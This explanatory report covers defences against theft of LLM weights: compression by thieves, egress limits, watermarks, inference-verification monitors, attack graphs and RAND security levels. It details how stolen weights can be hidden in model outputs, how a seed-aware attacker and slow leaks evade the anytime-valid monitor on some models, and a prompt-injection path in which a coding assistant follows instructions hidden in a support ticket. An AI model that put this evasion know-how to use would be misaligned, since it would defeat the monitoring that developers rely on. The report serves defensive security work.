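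*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a separate backup service. The attacker then needs to get only the encryption key out of the main systems, and the key is too small for its size to make that difficult.

### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple model of a theft through a public API. The attacker controls the inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't walk out with a disk. The owner inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker also controls. The theft then takes T days:

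T = M·c / (E·N·s)

- M is the size of the model in bits, before compression.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
- s is the share of the bits in an answer that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues use "compression ratio" (c) to mean the compressed size divided by the original size, so c is 1/32 for a model that becomes 32 times smaller. Many people would read the term as the number of times a file shrinks, but entering 32 would make compression increase the calculated time for the theft.

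The second formula gives the attacker's chance of finishing undetected:

(1−p)^T

Here p is the chance that the owner detects the theft on any one day. If p is 1%, a theft that takes 100 days has a 37% chance of success, and one that takes 10 days has a 90% chance. The owner can also raise p. At 20%, the ten-day theft would succeed only 11% of the time. In this calculation, a theft fails if the owner detects it before the last piece leaves, because part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

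Brown and colleagues chose inputs roughly suited to GPT-4: 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. The formula then gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time with c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.24 megabits | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 12 megabits | 118 days | 4 days |
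| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 243 megabits | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 9,243 megabits | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With p set at 0.1%, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83% for the text-only service, while for the services with speech or video, the attacker would very probably succeed even without compression.

These times depend heavily on the attacker having 200,000 accounts, which Brown and colleagues treat as the most an attacker could run among 100 million daily users without obvious signs. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years. Most companies have far fewer users, so this route would be very slow and an attacker would look for an open connection first.

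The formula also assumes p stays the same however much data the attacker moves. An attacker who uses more accounts or sends more data per day should be easier to notice, so the formula probably overstates the chance that a fast theft succeeds. It is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting whether a particular theft would succeed.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers often quantise models (store each weight in fewer bits) to run them on cheaper hardware. According to Brown and colleagues, this makes a model up to four times smaller with little loss. Developers can compress a model only so far, because it has to work immediately and at normal speed. A thief can compress it further and accept much more damage, because they can repair the model afterwards with more training on their own machines.

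Brown and colleagues tested this on two models. They compressed each model, restored it, trained it further and measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and original score | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
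| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The main result is for Qwen2-1.5B, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, the model scored only 1.6 points lower than the original, and the repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights. Brown and colleagues describe the compressed model as 16 times smaller, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 makes it about 14 times smaller. If the owner already stores the weights in 8 bits, as many do to save memory, the thief's copy is only about seven times smaller.

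The repaired model was clearly worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text, so it may have lost abilities that the MMLU exam doesn't test.

The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. But their best result does come from a single small model.

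#### Results for larger models

Brown and colleagues extrapolated their figures for larger models. They compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, making it 160 times smaller, and found that the restored weights remained close to the originals, but they didn't have the resources to fully evaluate the result. The small errors in the weights suggest that a thief might recover a working model, but only a test of the repaired model would show whether it still works.

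The abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The Qwen2 tests support roughly the lower end of that range, and the upper end depends on the extrapolation. The factor of 32 in the theft model means 0.5 bits per weight, which is slightly less than at the strongest compression in the Qwen2 tests. The small model lost eight points at that setting. A defender can reasonably plan for a factor of 14 and treat higher factors as possible for large models.

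Compression also gives the defender something to look for. The attacker has to compress the model inside the owner's network before sending it, which takes computing time and storage on machines that normally only answer requests. Brown and colleagues did not model this extra load, and they note that an attacker could spread the work out to make it less visible.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A traffic limit caps how much data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. It works even if no one recognises the data as stolen. Text answers are small, so a company can set a tight limit without affecting its customers. Brown and colleagues consider this one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

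A traffic limit needs some care in practice:

- It should cover the total as well as each machine. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which could be over before anyone can react.
- It should run on network equipment that an administrator of the inference server can't reconfigure, since the attacker may have become one.
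- It should cover every place that holds a copy. A limit on the inference server does nothing about a backup job with its own route to the internet.
- Systems that produce images, speech or video should run on machines without the LLM's weights. In the theft model above, a server that sends only text gives the attacker about a thousand times less room than one that also sends speech.
- Every outgoing message should match an incoming request. An intruder then can't start a transfer from inside without help from an outside account.

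#### Example – a traffic limit at Tarnby Parcels

Suppose Tarnby's model has 70 billion weights, and its support assistant sends 20,000 two-kilobyte replies a day. The replies add up to 40 megabytes, so a limit of 50 megabytes a day would be enough. The table compares that limit with a looser one. It assumes that all the traffic each limit allows is stolen data, which is the worst case, and that the chance of detection is 1% a day.

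| What the attacker takes | Size | At 1 gigabyte a day | At 50 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model at 16 bits | 140 gigabytes | 140 days, 24% success | 2,800 days, almost no chance |
| The model at 1.15 bits | 10 gigabytes | 10 days, 90% success | 200 days, 13% success |
| A 200-megabyte adapter | 0.2 gigabytes | 5 hours, over 99% success | 4 days, 96% success |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a second | Under a second |

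The tighter limit makes the model much harder to get out, even if the attacker compresses it. It has almost no effect on the theft of the adapter or the key, so Tarnby would have to protect those by restricting who can read them.

#### Developers that say they limit outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. Anthropic called the measure experimental and didn't say how high the limits were. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult for an attacker to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its network. The work had already helped its staff understand how data leaves the company's systems. Anthropic said ASL-3 was not meant to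 stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers.

*Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a different kind of limit, in which OpenAI's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that parts of OpenAI's infrastructure have no connection to outside networks. A list of approved destinations stops an intruder from sending files to their own server, but it doesn't cap how much data goes to an approved one. The list and a cap on data work well together, and the list is easier for an ordinary company to start with. Tarnby's inference server, for example, needs to reach only the assistant and the registry.

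### Changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to make a theft harder or easier to trace.

The first was extra training to make the model harder to compress. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this made compression only 3 to 10% harder, which would add at most about a day to a ten-day theft.

The second was to rearrange the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo the rearrangement. They did this for one layer of a model with little computation, but recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They conclude that the method isn't enough by itself.

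#### Forensic watermarks

The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark the owner adds by slightly changing selected weights. Each server's copy can carry a different mark that records where and when the owner installed that copy. If a stolen copy turns up, the owner reads the mark to learn which machine to investigate. The owner can also use the mark as evidence in a legal claim.

Watermarking one layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, as a thief might, and could still recover the whole watermark. They consider watermarking the most promising of the three methods because it takes little compute and worked in this test.

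Brown and colleagues' test was much milder than the theft they describe elsewhere in their paper. They fine-tuned the marked model on about 1.2 million tokens without first compressing its weights, while the thief in their compression experiment repairs the model with a billion tokens. They also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. It is therefore unclear whether a watermark would survive the kind of theft that worries them most.

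The owner also needs access to the weights of the suspected copy. This is easy if somebody posts the model publicly, as happened with one of Mistral's models. If a thief runs the model privately, the owner has no weights to examine. Watermarks are still worth the effort of adding them.

### Inference verification

If an attacker hides data in a model's answers, those answers differ from the ones the model would otherwise have given. Inference verification looks for this difference by recomputing the answers on a trusted machine.

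An LLM writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. (These are unrelated to the access tokens that prove an identity.) At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the serving software chooses one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second machine with the same model, question, settings and seed should therefore choose the same tokens.

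Rinberg and colleagues propose a system with three steps:

1. The API server logs each question and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and recomputes the answers.
3. The security team investigates if the differences exceed a set threshold.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verification server can process all its tokens in one pass. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

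#### Why some differences are harmless

Even uncompromised servers don't always repeat an answer exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add them up in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers branched at about 5% of the points they recorded. On their own machine running Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.2% of the points branched.

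An attacker can hide data within this normal variation, so verification can limit how much gets out but can't stop it completely. For each position in an answer, the verification server estimates which tokens an honest server might have chosen. If there are n such tokens, an attacker can send at most log₂ n bits at that position without being detected, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Adding up these limits gives the most an attacker could send by any method without failing the check.

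#### Results and inconsistent figures

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 questions, with answers of up to 500 tokens each. In their main result, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

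Two figures in the paper need correcting or checking before a defender uses them.

- The false-positive rate is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², which is 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 0.01%. In answers of 500 tokens, the first would mean five false flags per answer and the second one false flag in every 20 answers.
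- The paper's example is a one-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, for which the theft slows from about one day to more than 200. Gb normally means gigabits, and the theft would then take eight days even without verification. The example works only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes.

The example also assumes that, without verification, the attacker could fill all the traffic with stolen data. If only a tenth of it were usable, as Brown and colleagues assume, verification would slow the theft by a factor closer to 20. Compression would further reduce the defender's gain. Making the one-terabyte model 14 times smaller would cut the 200 days to about 14 and, at a 1% daily chance of detection, raise the attacker's chance of success from 13% to 87%.

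#### What has to be true for the limit to hold

The guarantee depends on several conditions, and an attacker who has taken over much of a company's network may be able to break some of them:

- The verification server is uncompromised and can't itself leak the weights.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the seed. Elsewhere the paper allows outside users to set it, but its own advice is that companies shouldn't let them.
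- No other channel exists, such as the timing of the answers or a direct connection to the internet.

Because of the last condition, verification is useful only after a company has closed its other outgoing connections. If one is still open, checking the model's answers gains the company nothing, because the attacker would use that connection instead. Rinberg and colleagues likewise present their system as one part of a wider defence that includes traffic limits and short-lived credentials. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up LLMs, which may let an attacker hide more data in the answers.

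### An alarm that can run indefinitely

Rinberg and colleagues rate single tokens and leave each company to decide when the ratings add up to an alarm. That decision is hard. If a company tests every answer with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 honest answers is over 99%. If it requires much stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it may miss a patient attacker who changes very little in each answer.

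Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a running score for this purpose. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds no matter how often or how long the company looks. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

- A is 1 if the answer contains a difference that honest rounding rarely causes, and 0 if it doesn't.
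- q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference.
- λ sets the size of the step. It is never negative, and the monitor chooses it from earlier answers only.

With honest traffic, A equals 1 no more often than q allows, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they set q too low by bad luck, so an alarm at 200 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for how unusual a difference must be to count.

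#### Which attackers it caught

The tests covered four models and two kinds of attacker, one who didn't know the seed and one who did and could therefore make the changes look more like ordinary rounding. For each setting, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a fixed set of test answers. The table shows the fastest leak they tried for the attacker who knew the seed.

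| Model | Seed unknown: answers before the alarm (median) | Seed known: bits leaked per token | Seed known: streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. Against the attacker with the seed, it worked on two models but failed almost completely on the other two, whose honest answers already differed three to four times as often per token. Slower leaks also escaped on the first two models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the monitor caught 46% of streams when the attacker halved the leak rate to 0.018 bits per token. Companies should therefore keep the seed off the inference server where they can, although this may require a separate trusted system to choose the tokens.

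Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned Rinberg and colleagues' rating into a simple alarm triggered by the first token rated dangerous. It went off in 98 to 100% of the honest streams and missed every attack without the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm, but it shows why a company can't use the ratings without a rule for combining them. The result for Llama-3.2-3B also bears on the disputed false-positive rate. The alarm went off in 98.4% of that model's honest streams, which is about what four flagged answers in 250 would produce. If each flagged answer contains one flagged token, roughly one token in 13,000 is flagged, which fits a rate of 0.01% much better than 1%.

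The 1% guarantee holds only if the company measures q while the server is known to be clean, and only as long as the questions, model, hardware and software stay the same. A change to any of them may require a new measurement. The tests also ran one request at a time. A busy commercial server would probably produce more differences without any tampering, which would make an attacker harder to detect.

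#### What can still leak

The undetected leaks are very slow. At 0.030 bits per token, an attacker would need about 2.6 trillion tokens to send Tarnby's model, even after compressing it to 10 gigabytes. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would take more than seven years to leak the model and about 53 days to leak the 200-megabyte adapter.

Leaking a small secret, such as an encryption key, takes far less output than leaking the weights. The 250 answers in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. An attacker who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only one key to decrypt it.

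## How far patching other weaknesses lowers the risk of theft

A limit on outgoing traffic does little to stop the theft of an adapter or an encryption key, so defenders also have to make it less likely that an attacker reaches either one. Most companies have more weaknesses than they can fix at once. Fixing a weakness lowers the risk of theft more when many routes to the weights depend on it and the remaining routes are difficult.

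### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram of the routes an attacker could take through a system. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, credits the term to two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, define the two parts of the diagram:

- Each node is a state of the attack, such as the machines the attacker has reached and the rights they have there.
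- Each edge is a single action that takes the attacker from one state to another. It has a probability of success or a cost.

Their system builds the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Its numbers for the same network therefore differ between a novice and an expert attacker.

The probability that an attack path succeeds is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps. Each is the chance that a step succeeds once the attacker has completed the steps before it. If the first step has a 50% chance and the second then has a 40% chance, the path has a 20% chance.

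Swiler and Phillips compared their method with SATAN, a scanner of the time that checked machines against a list of known weaknesses. SATAN identified weaknesses to fix, but it didn't show how several of them combined into an attack or which to fix first.

A cut is a set of steps whose removal closes every path to the target. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing show that finding the smallest set of security measures that makes a network safe is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Sheyner and Wing therefore use standard approximations in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*. A company that considers only the main routes to its model can often find a cut on a whiteboard, although Jha and colleagues consider drawing attack graphs by hand impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

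In practice, most measures make a step of an attack less likely to succeed without removing it completely, so a defender also needs to calculate how much risk remains.

### Example – two paths to Tarnby's registry

In the earlier Tarnby example, an engineer's coding assistant reads support tickets. Suppose Tarnby also has a notebook server, open to the internet so that its data scientists can work from home. The server holds no weights. An attacker could get a foothold through either the assistant or the server but would then need read access to the registry.

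The probabilities below are illustrative and cover one year.

| Path | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The coding assistant follows instructions hidden in a ticket | 0.3 |
| Injection | The assistant runs the attacker's code | 0.5 |
| Injection | The attacker keeps control of the engineer's computer | 0.4 |
| Server | The attacker takes over the notebook server through a software flaw | 0.2 |
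| Shared by both | The attacker gets from the foothold to read access to the registry | 0.5 |

The injection path gives the attacker a foothold with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. For the server path, the probability is 0.2. The risk of theft is the chance that at least one path works, multiplied by the chance of registry access:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.2)] = 12.4%

The next table shows the effect of different repairs.

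| Repair | Change in probability | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.4% |
| Restrict code execution by the assistant | 0.5 to 0.05 | 10.2% |
| Make the assistant completely immune to injection | 0.3 to 0 | 10.0% |
| Repair the server flaw | 0.2 to 0.02 | 3.9% |
| Restrict code execution and repair the server flaw | As above | 1.3% |
| Narrow registry access | 0.5 to 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Restrict code execution, repair the server flaw and narrow registry access | As above | 0.1% |

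Even if Tarnby eliminated prompt injection completely, a 10% risk of theft would remain because attackers could still use the server path. For the same reason, restricting code execution removes only about a sixth of the risk on its own, but it removes two thirds of the remaining risk once Tarnby has repaired the server flaw. A team that judged each measure separately might wrongly reject the restriction on code execution.

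Narrowing registry access lowers the risk of theft slightly more than the other two repairs combined, because both paths go through that step. However, this depends on how far Tarnby can narrow access. That step's probability has to fall below about 0.16 before narrowing access lowers the risk more than repairing the server flaw alone.

These figures are for the case where exfiltration always succeeds. With the strict traffic limit from the earlier example, an attacker had about a 13% chance of getting the compressed model out undetected, which would reduce the 12.4% risk to about 1.7%. For an adapter, the same limit would leave the risk at nearly 12%.

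#### The independence assumption

The formula assumes that success on one path doesn't change the chance of success on the other. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on configuring networks securely, warns that this may not hold because paths in an attack graph often overlap. At Tarnby, for example, an overworked security team might neglect both the coding assistant and the notebook server.

In this example the assumption makes little difference. The chance of a foothold must be between 20%, if the injection path works only when the server path does too, and 26%, if they never both work. The risk of theft is therefore between 10% and 13%.

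Two other simplifications can matter more:

- An attacker who gets past a strict control is probably more skilled than average and so more likely to complete the next step. If restricting code execution raised the chance of keeping control from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk with the server also repaired would be 1.6%, not 1.3%.
- The two footholds may not give equal access to the registry. If the notebook server needs to read the registry for its normal work, anyone who controls the server can copy the model. The risk would then be about 20%, however strictly Tarnby limited the engineer's account.

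#### Where the probabilities come from

Swiler and Phillips suggest asking experts, studying how often attackers succeed against similar networks, and running experiments. Jha and colleagues note that data may not exist for new vulnerabilities, so they designed their method to work when some probabilities are missing.

More recently, *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) scales each flaw's public exploitability score to a value between 0 and 1 and uses it to help estimate how likely a step is to succeed. This makes large attack graphs practical, but the score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit, not how often attackers succeed with it. Flaws in a company's own assistant usually have no public score.

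Defenders should therefore use such a calculation to compare repairs, and repeat it with higher and lower guesses for the inputs. If the same repair ranks first each time, the exact values don't matter much.

### Whether developers can patch prompt injection

A software update can fix the flaw in the notebook server, so that the request that exploited it fails every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

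In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a website and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

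An LLM has no mechanism for separating instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect attacks, mark outside text as data or train a model to favour their instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that companies should reduce the likelihood and impact of injection rather than expect to eliminate it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

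This is a strong argument but not a proof, and David C says only that a complete fix may never come. The newest models resist injection much better than those of 2025. In the formula, making injection ten times less likely would help Tarnby exactly as much as making code execution ten times less likely.

In practice, restricting code execution is more dependable than trying to block prompt injections. An attacker can reword a failed injection and try again, but a rule in ordinary code that denies the assistant a command tool applies however the prompt is worded.

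#### The reply from secure agent design

The strongest reply is that an application can be safe even if its model can be fooled. Parameterised queries prevent hostile text from running as a database command without having to detect that the text is hostile. An agent's developer can similarly use ordinary code to limit which actions are possible while the model is reading outside content.

David C accepts much of this. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on an LLM, and names 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sets out different architectures for different uses.

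He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its rights should drop to that person's. At Tarnby, a coding assistant that had opened a customer's ticket could do only what the customer may do, which doesn't include running code on an engineer's computer.

Like the two-model design described earlier, the rule suits summaries better than other work. To fix a fault that a customer reported, an assistant must both read the ticket and run code. Tarnby could have an engineer rewrite the request first, or let the assistant work in a sandbox without credentials. Either option would make the work slower or less convenient.

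The two positions are therefore compatible. Developers can't currently patch the model against every injection, but they can often close the route from an injection to the weights, which matters more for preventing model theft.

### How quickly companies need to update

A company remains exposed to a software flaw until the vendor writes a fix and the company installs it.

NVIDIA released its fix for the Triton vulnerability chain 81 days after Wiz reported it, and Google took 41 days to finish fixing the Vertex AI upload flaw. Two cases don't establish a typical repair time, but they show that customers can remain exposed for weeks with no update to install. Until there is one, they can only protect themselves in other ways, such as taking the server off the internet.

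Attackers now exploit newly public flaws on a large scale within days rather than weeks, according to Google Cloud findings for late 2025 reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Many companies take longer than that to patch. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, mentions a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, which the software's vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.

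The table shows why the interval between updates matters so much. It assumes that the vendor discloses the flaw and releases the fix at the same time, that attackers start exploiting the flaw five days later, and that the company installs all updates on a fixed schedule.

| Updates every | Longest exposure to a flaw | Average exposure to a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 days | 10.4 days |
| 14 days | 9 days | 2.9 days |
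| 7 days | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 5 days or less | None | None |

Moving from monthly to weekly updates cuts the average exposure by 97% in this example. If attackers needed only one day, the average would still fall by about 80%, from 14 days to 2.6. Companies should be able to install urgent fixes outside the schedule for any system that faces the internet or can read the weights.

An update doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside a machine. A company that updated late should check the machine for signs of intrusion and replace the credentials stored on it.

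### Unknown flaws

Attackers may also use zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about, so no update fixes them. RAND cites a Google count of about 30 zero-days discovered each year while attackers were already using them. The true number is higher, because some go undetected. An earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day stayed secret for five years after an exploit developer found it.

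Software for machine learning may be less secure than average. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, calls it "shockingly insecure" and gives three reasons: companies are rushing to market, the tools depend on very large amounts of other people's code, and usually nobody audits the firmware of graphics processors.

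The repaired notebook server may therefore be less safe than the example suggests. If unknown flaws left a 10% chance of a takeover instead of 2%, the risk after the update would be 7.7%, nearly twice the earlier result. The protection from narrow registry access doesn't depend on which flaw the attacker uses. If it limits the chance of success at the last step to 5%, even an attacker who is certain to get a foothold has only a 5% chance of reaching the weights.

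RAND applies the same idea in its recommendations for defending against stronger attackers, which call for two, four or eight independent layers of security. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 9% and through four is 0.8%. This holds only if the layers are independent, and two layers that rely on the same login system can fail together.

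### Attackers who switch paths

The formula allows for an attacker who tries both paths, but not for one who responds to a repair by putting more effort into the remaining path. Suppose that after Tarnby repairs the server, the attacker concentrates on the coding assistant and doubles the injection path's chance to 12%. The risk would then be 6.9% rather than 3.9%, so the repair would still help, but less than Tarnby expected.

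Some attackers have time for only one path and choose the easiest. Restricting code execution alone does not lower Tarnby's risk from these attackers, because they would use the server anyway.

Attackers gain little by switching paths if a control covers a step that every path shares. Tarnby's registry isn't such a step, because an attacker can copy the model from the nightly backup instead. If an outsider has a 3% chance of doing so, narrowing registry access leaves a total risk of 4.2% rather than 1.2%. RAND lists such additional copies as a separate attack vector and cites Uber, where attackers used less secure backups of databases that held user data.

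### Insiders and stolen passwords

Someone who already has permission to copy the weights can steal them without exploiting any flaw. Nevo gives the example of a company that grants 50 employees full read access and is 98% confident that each one won't leak the model. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident.

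The same reasoning applies to small teams. Suppose five people at Tarnby can copy the model, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it or losing their password to someone who leaks it. Together they add a risk of about 2.5%, which is about twice the 1.2% that remains on the outsider's paths after Tarnby narrows registry access. Giving only two people access would reduce the 2.5% to about 1%.

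Ordinary multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone, doesn't reliably prevent password theft. RAND describes a criminal service that bypasses it for $400 a month. Hardware security keys resist this kind of attack much better. They don't stop a dishonest employee, so RAND also recommends software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely.

Experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen at a leading AI company, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

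### RAND's attack vectors

RAND identified 38 ways an attacker could advance towards a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Regrouping them by how they relate to the path from an LLM flaw to the weights gives a rough idea of how much falls outside that path.

| Relation to the path | RAND's attack vectors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through an LLM application or machine-learning software | Prompt-triggered code execution, flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with its supply chain | 3 |
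| Ordinary weaknesses that could also serve as a step on the path | Other software flaws and zero-days, exposed credentials, privilege escalation, faults in access control, wrong settings, extra copies, other supply-chain attacks | 16 |
| Routes that repairs to the path would do little to prevent | Social engineering, password guessing, imitation of the model, wiretaps and side channels, physical access, bribery, extortion and other human routes | 19 |

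Half the vectors are in the last group, but they don't necessarily account for half the risk, since a military takeover and an attack on outdated software each count as one vector. RAND's experts rated how feasible each vector was for different attackers, and agreed that their estimates for the AI-specific vectors were very uncertain.

RAND lists prompt injection only where it leads to code execution. It left out other forms because they are less likely to be part of a theft of weights, which supports concentrating on the step from prompt injection to code execution.

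RAND warns that different kinds of attack can give attackers independent paths to the weights, so investing in defenses against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. In Tarnby's case, keeping software well updated wouldn't compensate for an unlocked server room.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, covers the techniques behind AI models rather than the weights. Its participants rated routes that go through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level. That finding applies only partly to weights, because they consist of billions of numbers, which an employee can't pass on in conversation the way they could a technique.

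### RAND's five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels, each for a stronger kind of attacker. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, moderately frequent updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Monitoring of all copies of the weights, hardware security keys, frequent updates |
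| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, very frequent updates, two independent layers |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, eight independent layers |

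The repairs in the Tarnby example belong mainly to the first three levels. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

RAND wrote these levels for companies that develop the most advanced models. A state is unlikely to make stealing a delivery company's model a top priority, so Tarnby could reasonably aim for SL2 and add the SL3 measures that protect against insiders. RAND generally advises companies to put one level properly in place before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply with each level.

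The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. They were particularly divided over limits on how much data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### An order of repair

The next calculation also includes the backup route and the people with access. With the same illustrative figures, Tarnby starts with a total risk of 17.1%. The table lists the repair that lowers the risk most, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

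| Order | Repair | Change | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow access to the registry | 0.5 to 0.05 | 6.6% |
| 2 | Protect the backup | 0.03 to 0.003 | 4.0% |
| 3 | Reduce the number of people who can copy the model | Five to two | 2.5% |
| 4 | Repair the notebook server and keep it updated | 0.2 to 0.02 | 1.7% |
| 5 | Restrict code execution by the coding assistant | 0.5 to 0.05 | 1.4% |

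Repairing the server would have been the second-best choice at the start, but it drops to fourth once the registry is harder to reach. The two remaining people with access account for most of the final 1.4% risk of theft.

This order does not account for cost. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), a case study of an industrial control system, gives each measure a direct cost in money and an indirect cost in downtime or inconvenience, and keeps the combinations with the best trade-offs between security and the two costs. Installing an available update may take an hour, while narrowing permissions can take weeks if nobody knows which programs depend on them. Tarnby should therefore update the notebook server or close it to the internet on the first day, and begin the work on permissions at the same time.

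The order is also based only on the risk of model theft. Tarnby's support assistant can leak customers' data without anyone accessing the weights, and a company more worried about such leaks would restrict the assistant's tools sooner.

For most companies that serve their own models, a sensible order is:

1. Apply urgent fixes to systems that face the internet or can read the weights, and take offline any that don't need to be reachable.
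2. List every copy of the weights, delete those that nobody needs, and narrow the read rights on the rest.
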